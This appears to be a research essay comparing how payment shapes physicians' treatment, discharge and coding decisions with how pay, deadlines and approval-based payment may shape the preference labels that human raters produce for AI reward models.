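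In an earlier study, Jacobson, O'Malley and Earle (2006) examined 9,357 Medicare patients whose cancer had spread, using data from 1995 to 1998. In contrast to the later study, they found that more generous payment had no measurable effect on whether physicians gave these patients chemotherapy. The effect on how physicians treated them was similar, with more generous payment leading physicians to prescribe more expensive drug combinations for breast, colorectal and lung cancer.

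Other researchers have found that physicians sometimes do less when fees rise and more when they fall. Clemens and Gottlieb cite Rice's 1983 study of an earlier merger of Medicare areas in Colorado, and work by Gruber and Owings in 1996. When Clemens and Gottlieb were writing, US government budget forecasters assumed that physicians would offset 30% to 50% of a fee cut by increasing volume. Clemens and Gottlieb instead found that physicians provided more care when fees rose, perhaps because higher fees also encouraged investment in equipment. It is therefore hard to predict how a change in fees will affect the total amount of care without knowing how much of a physician's income is at stake. The switch between drugs is a simpler case because each drug contributed only part of an oncologist's income. Prescriptions shifted toward the drugs that had become relatively more profitable.

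### Discharged on the profitable day

Payment can also affect the timing of a decision. Long-term care hospitals treat very ill patients for an average of 25 days or more. From 2007 to 2012, Medicare paid these hospitals about $1,300 a day until a patient's stay reached a threshold day, about $13,500 more on that day, and nothing afterwards. A hospital lost the $13,500 if it discharged a patient the day before the threshold, and bore the additional cost if it kept the patient past it.

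Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, found that the share of stays ending on a given day jumped from 2% to 9% exactly at the threshold. Patients who left on that day were much healthier than those who had left earlier. They were more likely to go home or to a less intensive facility, and less likely to die soon afterwards. This suggests that hospitals had been keeping patients who were well enough to leave. The $13,500 went to the hospital, so the pattern also shows that an employer's financial interest can affect decisions about individual patients.

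It is less clear whether the delays harmed patients. About 30% of these patients die within 90 days of admission, so a serious danger might be expected to raise the death rate, but Einav and colleagues found no compelling evidence that it did. They note that the delays could have harmed patients without killing them. Eliason, Grieco and colleagues studied the same payment rule in *Strategic Patient Discharge* and concluded that it led to worse outcomes for patients. They also found more strategic discharging at for-profit hospitals and at hospitals that large chains had acquired, so evidently not all facilities gave money the same weight.

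### Fees, salaries and fixed payments in practice

In the studies so far, the price of a service changed while physicians stayed under the same general payment system. Comparing payment systems is harder because other things usually differ too. Ellis and McGuire cite a study of a Seattle health maintenance organisation, an insurer that provides care to its members for a fixed premium. Its members had about 40% fewer hospital admissions than people with full fee-for-service insurance, and their care cost about 25% less. But such organisations also supervise their physicians more closely, so payment may explain only part of the difference.

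*How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen, 2011) reviews several other comparisons. In Norway, Sørensen and Grytten found that primary care physicians on fee-for-service had more consultations than those on salaries, even after allowing for differences in who chose each system. In Quebec, Dumont and colleagues studied physicians who moved from fee-for-service to a base wage with smaller fees. These physicians provided fewer services but spent more time on each, a change that a count of services would have missed.

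Randomised trials are rare. *Prepayment with office-based physicians in publicly funded programs* reports one from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The trial randomly assigned physicians who treated children to receive either double the usual fee for each visit or capitation with a share of the financial risk of the children's care. Capitation did not reduce visits to office-based physicians compared with ordinary Medicaid, which pays low fees. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial, and report that the high-fee group had more visits than the capitation group. Both findings can be true, since a very low fee gives a physician little more reason to see a child than no fee per visit.

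Conrad, Maynard and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that how primary care physicians were paid had no significant relationship with how much care their patients used or what it cost. The characteristics of patients, physicians and insurance plans mattered more. This finding and the Medicare results can both be true, because the Medicare results come from specific changes in what each service earned, while knowing that a physician is paid by "salary" or "fee-for-service" only roughly indicates what the physician gains from the next decision.

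### Playing doctor for real money

A laboratory experiment can vary payment while holding everything else constant. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues asked 42 medical students at the University of Bonn to act as physicians and randomly assigned 20 of them to fee-for-service and 22 to capitation. Each student treated the same 15 imaginary patients, choosing from 0 to 10 services for each. A table on the screen showed how much each choice would earn the student and benefit the patient.

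The patients were imaginary, but the researchers converted the benefits of the students' decisions into money and gave it to a charity that pays for cataract operations. The donation came to about €274, enough to treat nine people. It gave the students a reason to care about the patients' benefit without the researchers experimenting on real patients.

The 15 patients needed an average of five services. Students provided an average of 6.6 under fee-for-service and 4.4 under capitation, a third fewer. The effect on patients depended on how much care they needed.

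| Services the patient needed | Average under fee-for-service | Average under capitation | Benefit lost under fee-for-service | Benefit lost under capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Patients who needed little care did better under capitation, and those who needed more tended to do better under fee-for-service. Only the difference for patients who needed three services was statistically significant. The average loss was similar under the two systems (10% and 13%), so averaging over all patients would have hidden most of this pattern.

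Students gave up a good deal of profit for their patients. A student who cared only about profit would have provided an average of nine services under fee-for-service and none under capitation. The students moved about 40% of the way from the patients' ideal to the most profitable choice under fee-for-service, and only 12% of the way under capitation. One possible reason for the difference is that, for two of the three types of patient, providing one service too many did less harm than providing one too few. No student chose the most profitable option every time, but only six of the 42 always chose what was best for the patient.

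Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020), in *Custom-made health-care*, repeated the experiment in Montreal with 23 students from health care disciplines, but had each student treat some patients under fee-for-service and others under capitation. The fee-for-service patients received more than twice as many services, so the students were adjusting treatment to each patient's payment scheme rather than treating everyone in the same style. The researchers classified about half the students as profit maximisers and no more than two as benefit maximisers.

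Halfway through, Keser and colleagues cut the capitation payment by 20%. The students did not reduce care for those patients, or give the fee-for-service patients more to recover the money. The simple model predicts this when α is constant. The oncologists behaved differently, but they faced a real threat to their incomes, while the students had lost a few cents per patient.

*Looking inside the lab* (Finocchiaro Castro, Guccio and Romeo, 2024) reviewed 56 experiments on the supply of health care, 31 of them about payment. The pattern from Bonn recurs in several. Reducing the fee for each service changes treatment, unlike reducing the lump sum. In an experiment by Di Guida and colleagues with 38 medical students, lower fees led to less overtreatment. Patients whom additional care would harm were also less likely to receive too much of it.

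One experiment in the review, by Lagarde and Blaauw, measured both the quantity and the quality of work by 132 medical students. Fee-for-service produced the most work and capitation the least, but quality was highest under a salary. Participants also did better when their work benefited patients. Neither result would be visible in an experiment where participants only choose a number from a table.

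### Would real physicians behave like this?

Most of the people in these experiments are students. Only 11 of the 56 studies in the review included physicians, and those 11 averaged about 65 physicians each. Physicians have little spare time, and the sums that researchers can offer mean less to them than to students.

In experiments, the effect of payment depends on which students take part. Hennig-Schmidt and Wiesen ran an experiment with 86 participants, about half of them medical students. The other participants provided more services under fee-for-service and fewer under capitation, while the medical students were more willing to give up profit for the patient. Brosig-Koch and colleagues also found that medical students responded less to payment. Medical training may produce this concern for patients, or medicine may attract people who already have it, and these comparisons cannot show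 which explanation is right.

The wording of the task may also contribute. Reif, Hafner and Seebauer (2020), in *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, gave some students a decision about a "patient", a "physician" and an "insurer", and others the same decision about participants A, B and C. The medical wording made people slightly more generous to the patient. The doctors who took part, only about 20 of them, behaved much like the students who saw the medical wording.

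A larger comparison by Wang and colleagues included 99 physicians and 178 medical students. According to the 2024 review, the two groups cared about patients about equally. Reif and colleagues had earlier described the same research as finding that doctors provided less benefit to patients than the students did. Neither account suggests that experienced physicians are much less sensitive to money than students.

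The sums at stake in the Bonn experiment were small for both students and patients. Under capitation, a student earned about 12 cents more by providing no services instead of five. It is therefore hard to say whether larger sums would make people more selfish or more careful. The students also knew exactly which treatment was best, whereas real physicians often don't, and uncertainty makes it easier to believe that the profitable treatment is also the right one. Because the experiments leave out this uncertainty, they may underestimate the effect of payment on difficult decisions.

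### People choose how they are paid

In real medicine, physicians have some choice over how they are paid, which random assignment also removes. Brosig-Koch and colleagues let participants choose between fee-for-service and capitation in an experiment with 185 people, 28 of them medical students. Most preferred fee-for-service, whichever system they had experienced before. Participants who preferred fee-for-service were less concerned with patients' benefit than those who preferred capitation, both before and after choosing.

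This kind of sorting distorts comparisons between systems, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In the earlier example, suppose half of all physicians have an α of 1 and half have an α of 0.5. If a health system assigned them at random, they would provide an average of 6.5 services under fee-for-service and 2 under capitation. If everyone with the lower α chose fee-for-service and everyone else chose capitation, the averages would be 7 and 3. The gap would shrink from 4.5 services to 4, so a simple comparison would slightly underestimate the effect of payment on quantity. It would also make capitation look better for patients than it is, because the physicians most likely to undertreat under capitation would have chosen fee-for-service.

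Employers also choose which physicians to hire, and their interests can have the opposite effect. Ellis and McGuire predict that hospitals receiving a fixed sum per patient will compete for physicians who put less weight on patients' benefit, since those physicians use fewer of the hospital's resources. If such hospitals hired only the physicians with an α of 0.5, each of their patients in the example would receive one service.

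## What happens when a model learns from decisions that payment has shaped?

When payment changes what physicians do, it also changes the medical records that developers use to train models. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure illness imperfectly, so a model trained on them can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgement. Models trained on medical records are the closest precedent for a reward model trained on the choices of paid raters.

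### What a recorded diagnosis measures

Mullainathan and Obermeyer give the example of a model that predicts strokes from hospital records. Some of its strongest predictors were unsurprising, such as an earlier stroke or heart disease. Others were an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis. This second group are more plausibly signs that a person readily goes to the doctor than causes of stroke, and such a person's stroke is more likely to appear in the records.

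A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care, a physician orders the right tests, and someone writes down the diagnosis. Suppose two groups each have 20 strokes per 1,000 people. In the first group, 90% of those who have a stroke seek care and physicians diagnose 90% of those who do, so the records contain about 16 strokes per 1,000 people. In the second group, 60% seek care and physicians diagnose 70% of those, so the records contain about 8. A model trained on the records would predict about twice the risk for the first group.

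Real records have gaps of this kind. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used later evidence to identify strokes that physicians had missed during emergency visits in Florida. Physicians missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less.

Payment can affect which tests patients get and what goes in their records. Higher Medicare fees led to more MRI scans, and a scan can find a stroke that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Some payers also pay more for patients whose records show more serious illness, which gives hospitals and insurers a reason to record more of it. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites an estimate that more generous coding of hospital stays added $14.6 billion to US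 hospital payments in 2019. It also cites Kaiser Permanente's agreement to pay $556 million to resolve the US Justice Department's allegations of fraudulent coding. A model trained on such codes could overestimate how sick some patients are.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, and use commercial algorithms to choose those patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used algorithm with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

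The hospital's system automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8.

The gap arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict whose care would cost the most, while the health systems wanted to find the patients who needed the most care. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on care for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

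A developer who tested only how well the algorithm predicted cost could easily have missed the problem. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health, which they measured using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Billing can influence diagnoses, but it has much less influence on the other two measures. They calculated that removing the gap in health at a given score would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

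According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target, which combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This target was closer to what the algorithm's users wanted, and it reduced one measure of the bias by 86% (84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*).

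The study is only partly about incentives, because it traces the gap to unequal access rather than to fees that rewarded physicians for neglecting Black patients. But it shows that a model can accurately learn a spending pattern that nobody meant to teach it.

### AI scribes and higher bills

AI is now also changing the records themselves. An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and writes the physician's notes, and some scribes also suggest billing codes. Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways a scribe can raise a physician's income. Fuller notes can justify billing a visit as more complex, the scribe can suggest codes the physician would have left out, and the physician can use the time saved to see more patients.

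Better evidence comes from researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe increased their output by 5.8%, measured in the resource scores that Medicare uses to set fees. Advisory Board puts the gain at about $3,000 a year for each physician. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims. The other 867 physicians provide a comparison, but adoption was not random, and total output could have risen because of more visits as well as higher codes.

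Trilliant Health examined billing codes at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. In one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%. It is unclear how much of the increase the scribes caused. The analysis had no comparison group, the official rules for choosing a code changed in 2021, and most adoption of AI scribes came late in the period. An earlier Trilliant analysis also found that coding levels had risen in physicians' offices generally.

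Insurers and healthcare providers disagree about how AI tools affect coding. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that an association of insurers found a significant increase in one diagnosis related to blood loss among maternity patients. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that claims that AI tools have raised coding intensity are unsubstantiated, and points to other causes such as an ageing population. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, an executive at Riverside Health says that the system's codes did rise with its scribe, because the notes were more complete. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers the accuracy of these tools hard to verify and their overall effect on spending uncertain.

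The new records are better training data if physicians used to leave out real problems, but worse if scribes make the same patients look sicker. Whichever explanation is right, a model trained to predict high-level billing for new patients in the system above would learn a rate of about 61% from the 2018 records and 80% from the 2024 records. The studies of scribes measured bills but did not train models on them.

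### Mistakes that payment cannot explain

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) provides strong evidence that payment is not the main problem with medical decisions, and that a model trained on them does not mostly inherit payment's effects. The paper examines how emergency physicians decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery, using a model that allows for both financial incentives and honest mistakes.

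Leaving out the cost of treatment and the errors of the test itself, their physician's rule is roughly

test if h × B > c − ν

Here h is the physician's estimate of the chance of a blockage, B is the benefit of finding one, c is the cost of the test, and ν is what the physician gains by ordering it. If B is $50,000 and c is $5,000, a physician with nothing to gain tests everyone whose risk is above 10%. If each test earns the physician $2,000, the threshold falls to 6%. Patients with risks between 6% and 10% then get tests they should not have, but nobody above 10% goes without. Being paid to test can therefore produce too many tests but not too few. A physician who misjudges risk can test some patients who don't need it and fail to test others who do, by overestimating risk in the first group and underestimating it in the second.

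Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, based on what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. They then checked its predictions on patients whose records were not used in training.

Over-testing was easier to assess because the tests had results. Among tested patients, 1% of the tenth with the lowest predicted risk went on to treatment, compared with 55% of the tenth with the highest. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained in the lowest-risk fifth and about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. Although 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, the average over all tests was about $90,000, which would have looked acceptable.

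Under-testing is harder to establish because untested patients have no test results. Physicians tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they could see and talk to the patients, which gave them information the model lacked. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the high-risk patients whom physicians had not tested would find 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as the physicians had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added data from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. The original model also used what later happened to untested patients, but it had test results only for people whom physicians chose to test, and it exaggerated the risk of the others.

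They therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 8.3% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm, or were found to have a blockage or heart damage. Widely used clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk is 2%. Physicians could have recognised the danger and decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. But physicians give an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble, and 4.3% of the high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG still had one of these events.

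The third check compared hospital shifts on which staff tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. On average, arriving during a shift with more testing made no measurable difference to a patient's health. For the highest-risk patients, arriving during the shifts with the most testing rather than the least cut the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This was not a randomised trial, and staff on those shifts might have provided better care in other ways. But generally better care should also have helped lower-risk patients, who did no better on those shifts.

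The number of missing tests is much less certain. Estimates range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number the hospital performed, depending on the assumptions. A further analysis of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients classified 52.6% of tests as wasteful and estimated that the missing tests equaled at least 17.9% of those performed.

The formula gives physicians the same ν for every patient, but their incentives may have varied. If some patients' insurance paid poorly, that could explain why those patients went untested. The Medicare analysis makes this explanation less convincing, because all its patients had the same fee-for-service insurance.

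Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that physicians use too simple a picture of risk. The statistical model that best matched whom physicians tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who had a blockage used 224. Physicians also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Baicker and Obermeyer (2022) call such errors "behavioral hazard", in contrast to moral hazard. This distinction matters because shifts that tested less also tested fewer high-risk patients. Paying physicians to order fewer tests could save money on people who do not need them but leave more heart attacks undiagnosed.

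If a company finds that its raters favour long answers, it cannot assume that pay is the cause. Raters may sincerely mistake length or confidence for quality, and a better contract would not necessarily correct that mistake.

### When no outcome arrives

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that developers often train an algorithm to predict behaviour when they want to know what lies behind it. For example, a recommendation system predicts clicks, which can be mindless, but its designers hope to learn what people like. Reward models likewise predict which response a paid rater would choose, while the company hopes to learn which response is better. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) raises the same issue about AI that diagnoses heart attacks, asking "which variable is it predicting?"

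The medical researchers could find mistakes in physicians' decisions because they compared the decisions with measures that did not depend on what a hospital had billed. They took deaths from Social Security records and used a blood test to confirm damage to the heart.

Some preference labels allow a similar check. Anyone can run a computer program to see whether it works, and Nvidia's code-only reward model did little better than chance on a test of correctness. But if a rater prefers one condolence letter to another, no later event is likely to show whether the rater was right. A second model's disagreement with the rater does not settle the matter either. When the heart-attack model disagreed with physicians, the physicians in many cases had information that the model lacked.

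Experiments on pay would face the same limit. Reversing a bonus can show what raters choose once the effect of money cancels out, but not whether their judgement is any good. A vendor could also copy the comparison of hospital shifts by randomly giving the same pairs of responses to two teams. It would see where the teams differed, but would have no equivalent of the death records for checking which team was right.

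## How does pay change the labels that raters give?

Raters usually earn the same whichever response they choose, unlike a fee-for-service physician, who earns more from some treatments than from others. Pay is therefore more likely to affect labels by changing how carefully raters read, or by giving them a reason to choose the response a reviewer is likely to approve.

### How a rater's position differs from a physician's

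| | Physician | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| What pay depends on | Often, which treatment the patient receives | Usually time worked or items finished, sometimes a reviewer's approval |
| Who sees the harm | The physician may watch the patient get worse | Users whom the rater never meets |
| Professional norms | Long training, a licence and a code of ethics | Project guidelines, plus whatever norms an expert brings from another profession |
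| Liability | Lawsuits and loss of the licence | Loss of pay or of the account |
| Room for discretion | Wide where guidelines leave the decision open | Wide where both responses are acceptable, within written instructions |

The medical students in Bonn gave up a good deal of profit for patients they would never meet, but a table on the screen showed them how much each choice would help. Raters have no such table, and many do not know whose model they are training. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, or for its competitors. Outlier gave its projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and one language specialist said that workers were forbidden to discuss who the client might be.

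A rater may therefore give less weight than a physician to the person the decision affects, which in Ellis and McGuire's terms is a lower α. But the rater is usually less tempted to act against that person's interests. A surgeon who decides not to operate loses a fee, while a rater on a flat rate loses only the time it takes to find out which response is better.

### What the physician evidence predicts

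Studies of physicians can support predictions about raters only by analogy. Medicare's fees had their largest effects on elective care, where the patient's need was open to judgement, so pay that depends on approval should affect raters' labels most when neither response is clearly better.

The formula for raters gives the same result. Suppose reviewers' preference for long answers subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds that a rater chooses the shorter response. If careful raters would choose the shorter response 50% of the time, its share falls to 35%, but if they would choose it 95% of the time, its share falls only to 91%.

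Haste can produce the opposite pattern. A rater who flips a coin on 30% of all items lowers a 95% share to about 82%, but a 60% share only to 57%, because random answers pull shares toward 50% and the larger share starts further away. However, clear cases take less effort to judge, so a rater in a hurry may judge those carefully and guess on the difficult ones. The prediction about close comparisons is therefore more certain for raters who seek approval than for raters who save effort.

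When Medicare cut what it paid the oncologists for drugs, they treated more patients. A rater whose rate falls might likewise do more work to recover the income. A rater paid by the item could do this by spending less time on each one, while a rater paid by the hour would have to work longer and would be more tired when judging. Either could lower η, the share of items that the rater actually considers, even though the lower rate applies equally to both responses.

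### What raters earned in 2025 and 2026

Advertised pay for AI training varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares platforms by their median advertised rates for roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the rates for work in law, medicine and finance were $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Workers may receive less than the advertised rates, and "AI training" includes writing prompts and marking criteria as well as comparing responses.

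Generalists earn much less. The trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. About two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

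Unpaid training lowers the real rate further. A British literature student told AlgorithmWatch that he had done about 36 hours of paid work for Outlier at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers said they actually earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. People with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so these figures do not show what a typical rater earns. Scale AI told the Dutch research organisation SOMO that its safeguards keep earnings on another of its platforms, Remotasks, at or above local minimum wages.

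Pay can also fall for what appears to be the same work. In November 2025 the data company Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had more than 5,000 workers at its peak and included ranking the outputs of different models. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor then offered them a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who moved to Nova said the tasks were the same. Mercor called the report inaccurate but would not say which details it disputed, and added that it always describes such work as temporary. Two months earlier, its chief executive had said the company paid an average of $95 an hour. That average could be correct if many well-paid experts offset the people earning $16.

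A contractor would have to work 31% more hours on Nova to earn as much as on Musen. Mercor's email offered "higher hour caps", so at least some contractors could try to make up the difference. The income effect seen among oncologists would appear in this situation, but nobody has published data on how much the contractors worked or how well.

The level of pay also affects who does the rating. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do the work in their spare time, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A company that offers $300 an hour for legal work can attract lawyers who notice a misquoted statute, while one that offers $24 may have to accept people who miss it. In the formula, this changes q, the quality that a careful rater would see. A pay cut could also change q,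 because only raters with other options can leave. One contractor on Nova told Business Insider that many had wanted to boycott the project but could not afford to.

### Working against the clock

A time limit can give raters an incentive to hurry even when they are paid by the hour. Software on Outlier's platform timed the work, and several workers told AlgorithmWatch that when the time ran out they could either give up the task and stop earning or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects they received nothing for a task they had not finished by the end of this overtime. A teacher in the United States spent two hours reworking a document and corrected one of the two problems the system had flagged, but was facing no payment because they could not find the other.

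Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour for up to an hour on each task, and $8 an hour after that. A 40-minute comparison pays $10, and the rater gains nothing by rushing it. An 80-minute comparison pays $17.67, or $13.25 an hour. If overtime ends after 75 minutes, the 80-minute comparison pays nothing. A capped hourly rate therefore encourages haste only on long tasks, which most need the time, whereas a piece rate encourages it on every task.

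Long-term care hospitals discharged unusually many patients on the day of Medicare's large payment. If raters respond to a deadline in the same way, their submissions should bunch just before time runs out, and these labels should be less reliable than labels submitted earlier on tasks of similar difficulty. Vendors that time their raters already have the records to check this.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The organisers conclude that these conditions make AI systems riskier. The answers make that plausible, but they are workers' opinions about their own jobs, and the organisers did not compare labels from rushed and unrushed raters.

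Irregular work may cause tiredness as well as haste. One Outlier worker in Portugal described people staying up all night to claim tasks as soon as they appeared. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, whose first Mercor project paused two days after she joined and ended soon afterwards. One Sunday evening, Mercor offered her another project, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake, because she feared that this project would disappear too, not because of the rate for each conversation.

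### Pay that depends on approval

Raters who are paid only if the client approves their work have a reason to choose the answer they expect the client to prefer. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* describes online platforms that treat raters as independent contractors and pay for each task only if the client judges the work good enough. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned roughly $20 to $30 comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier over around three days. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach and paid nothing.

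A rater in this position has to guess what the client will accept, often without knowing who the client is. A rater who guesses that clients like long, confident or polite answers has a reason to choose them. These reports do not show that reviewers rejected labels for favouring the wrong response, and a platform might reject only obviously careless work. But a rater who does not know the rule may still choose the answers that seem most likely to be accepted.

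A rater can stand to lose much more than the payment for one label. A rater who earns the survey's median of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, and has no other work available, would lose $4,350 by losing a project with ten weeks left. If choosing the shorter response adds one chance in 10,000 of losing the project, that choice has an expected cost of about 43 cents. In the earlier example, where λ was 3 per dollar, 13 cents was enough to reverse a pair on which 60% of careful raters preferred the shorter response.

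Few people could estimate such a small risk, and fewer would use it in a calculation, so a rater who fears losing the project would more likely adopt a habit, such as choosing whichever answer looks easier to defend. The rater would then apply this habit to every close pair, including those that no reviewer sees.

Physicians face a similar problem when an insurer refuses a claim, but the refusal usually concerns one treatment, and they keep their licence and their other patients. A rater may depend on one platform for all of their income.

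### Experiments with ordinary pay

In many jobs, payment by results makes people produce more. Han and Yi (2026), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption and Labor Productivity*, cite two well-known examples. Lazear found in 2000 that a switch from fixed to performance pay raised productivity, partly because people worked harder and partly because different people took the job. Shearer's field experiment in 2004 found higher output under piece rates than under fixed wages. Lazear's workers fitted car windscreens and Shearer's planted trees, and an employer can count and inspect both. A vendor can count labels just as easily, but it cannot see whether the rater read the responses. This is a danger because people paid on an imperfect measure of their job move their effort towards what is measured (Holmström and Milgrom 1991, also cited by Han and Yi).

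An early experiment on crowd work fits this account. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk small jobs such as putting pictures in order. Workers who were paid more did more jobs but did not do them better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. But the form of payment did matter in a word-puzzle task, where paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

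If preference labelling works like the tasks Mason and Watts studied, restoring the $5 an hour that Mercor's contractors lost would not by itself make them more careful, although it might keep better raters on the project. But those tasks were simple, had checkable answers and paid a few cents, and the workforce has changed a great deal since 2009. Their result is a reason to doubt that higher pay automatically produces better labels, but it does not show how a lawyer paid $400 an hour would respond.

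Later research with crowd workers is extensive, but it shows less about the effects of pay than it could because researchers have rarely designed their payments carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of how crowd workers make decisions with AI assistance. In 47 of them, the researchers reported combining a base payment with a bonus, and in many others they reported only a base payment. Most did not explain how they had chosen the amount. One study paid $1 plus a $2 bonus to encourage good work, while another paid a flat $2.50. Differences in results between two such studies could come from the payment, the task or the participants, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of payment. Kaur and colleagues also warn that the money may matter more to crowd workers than the imagined stakes of the decision. A worker playing the part of a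 judge or a doctor may be thinking mainly about the pay. Raters are in a similar position when their instructions ask them to imagine what a user would want.

### Pay and the use of AI

A rater can now save effort by asking a chatbot which response is better. If a comparison pays $5, a rater who spends 20 minutes judging it carefully earns $15 an hour, while one who copies a chatbot's verdict in four minutes earns $75 an hour.

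In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers who did their summarising task on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. Models are much better now, which makes them more tempting to use. But writing a summary takes more effort than choosing between two responses, so the estimate may not apply to preference labels.

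Han and Yi tested how the form of pay affects this choice. They recruited 289 participants, mostly students, to a laboratory at Peking University and randomly gave 208 of them access to a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for a fee of 0.25 yuan per task. They also randomly assigned each participant to one of three forms of pay. Under fixed pay, anyone who passed an easy minimum standard received the same amount. Under performance pay, better work earned more. In a tournament, pay depended on a participant's rank in a group of ten.

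Each participant did three office tasks: correcting a flawed news release, predicting which of two online videos had more views, and dividing a charity's budget between projects. Among those with access to the model, participants on fixed pay used it for 44.8% of tasks. Performance pay raised this by 15.3 percentage points and tournaments by 12.2, after adjusting for differences between participants and sessions. Both estimates have standard errors of 5.7 points, so the true effects could be considerably larger or smaller.

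| Task | Used the model under fixed pay | Change under performance pay | Change under a tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a news release | 47.1% | +23.1 points | +19.1 points |
| Choosing the more popular video | 25.7% | +4.9 points | +7.8 points |
| Dividing a budget | 61.4% | +17.4 points | +8.8 points |

The video task most resembles preference labelling, since participants chose between two options and briefly explained each choice. Neither effect on that task was statistically significant, but with about 70 people on each form of pay, the data do not rule out an increase of 15 points. Han and Yi suggest that participants saw little use for a language model there because it would not know what was popular. Their other results support this, since better-rewarded participants used the model more only when they thought it was at least as good at the task as they were.

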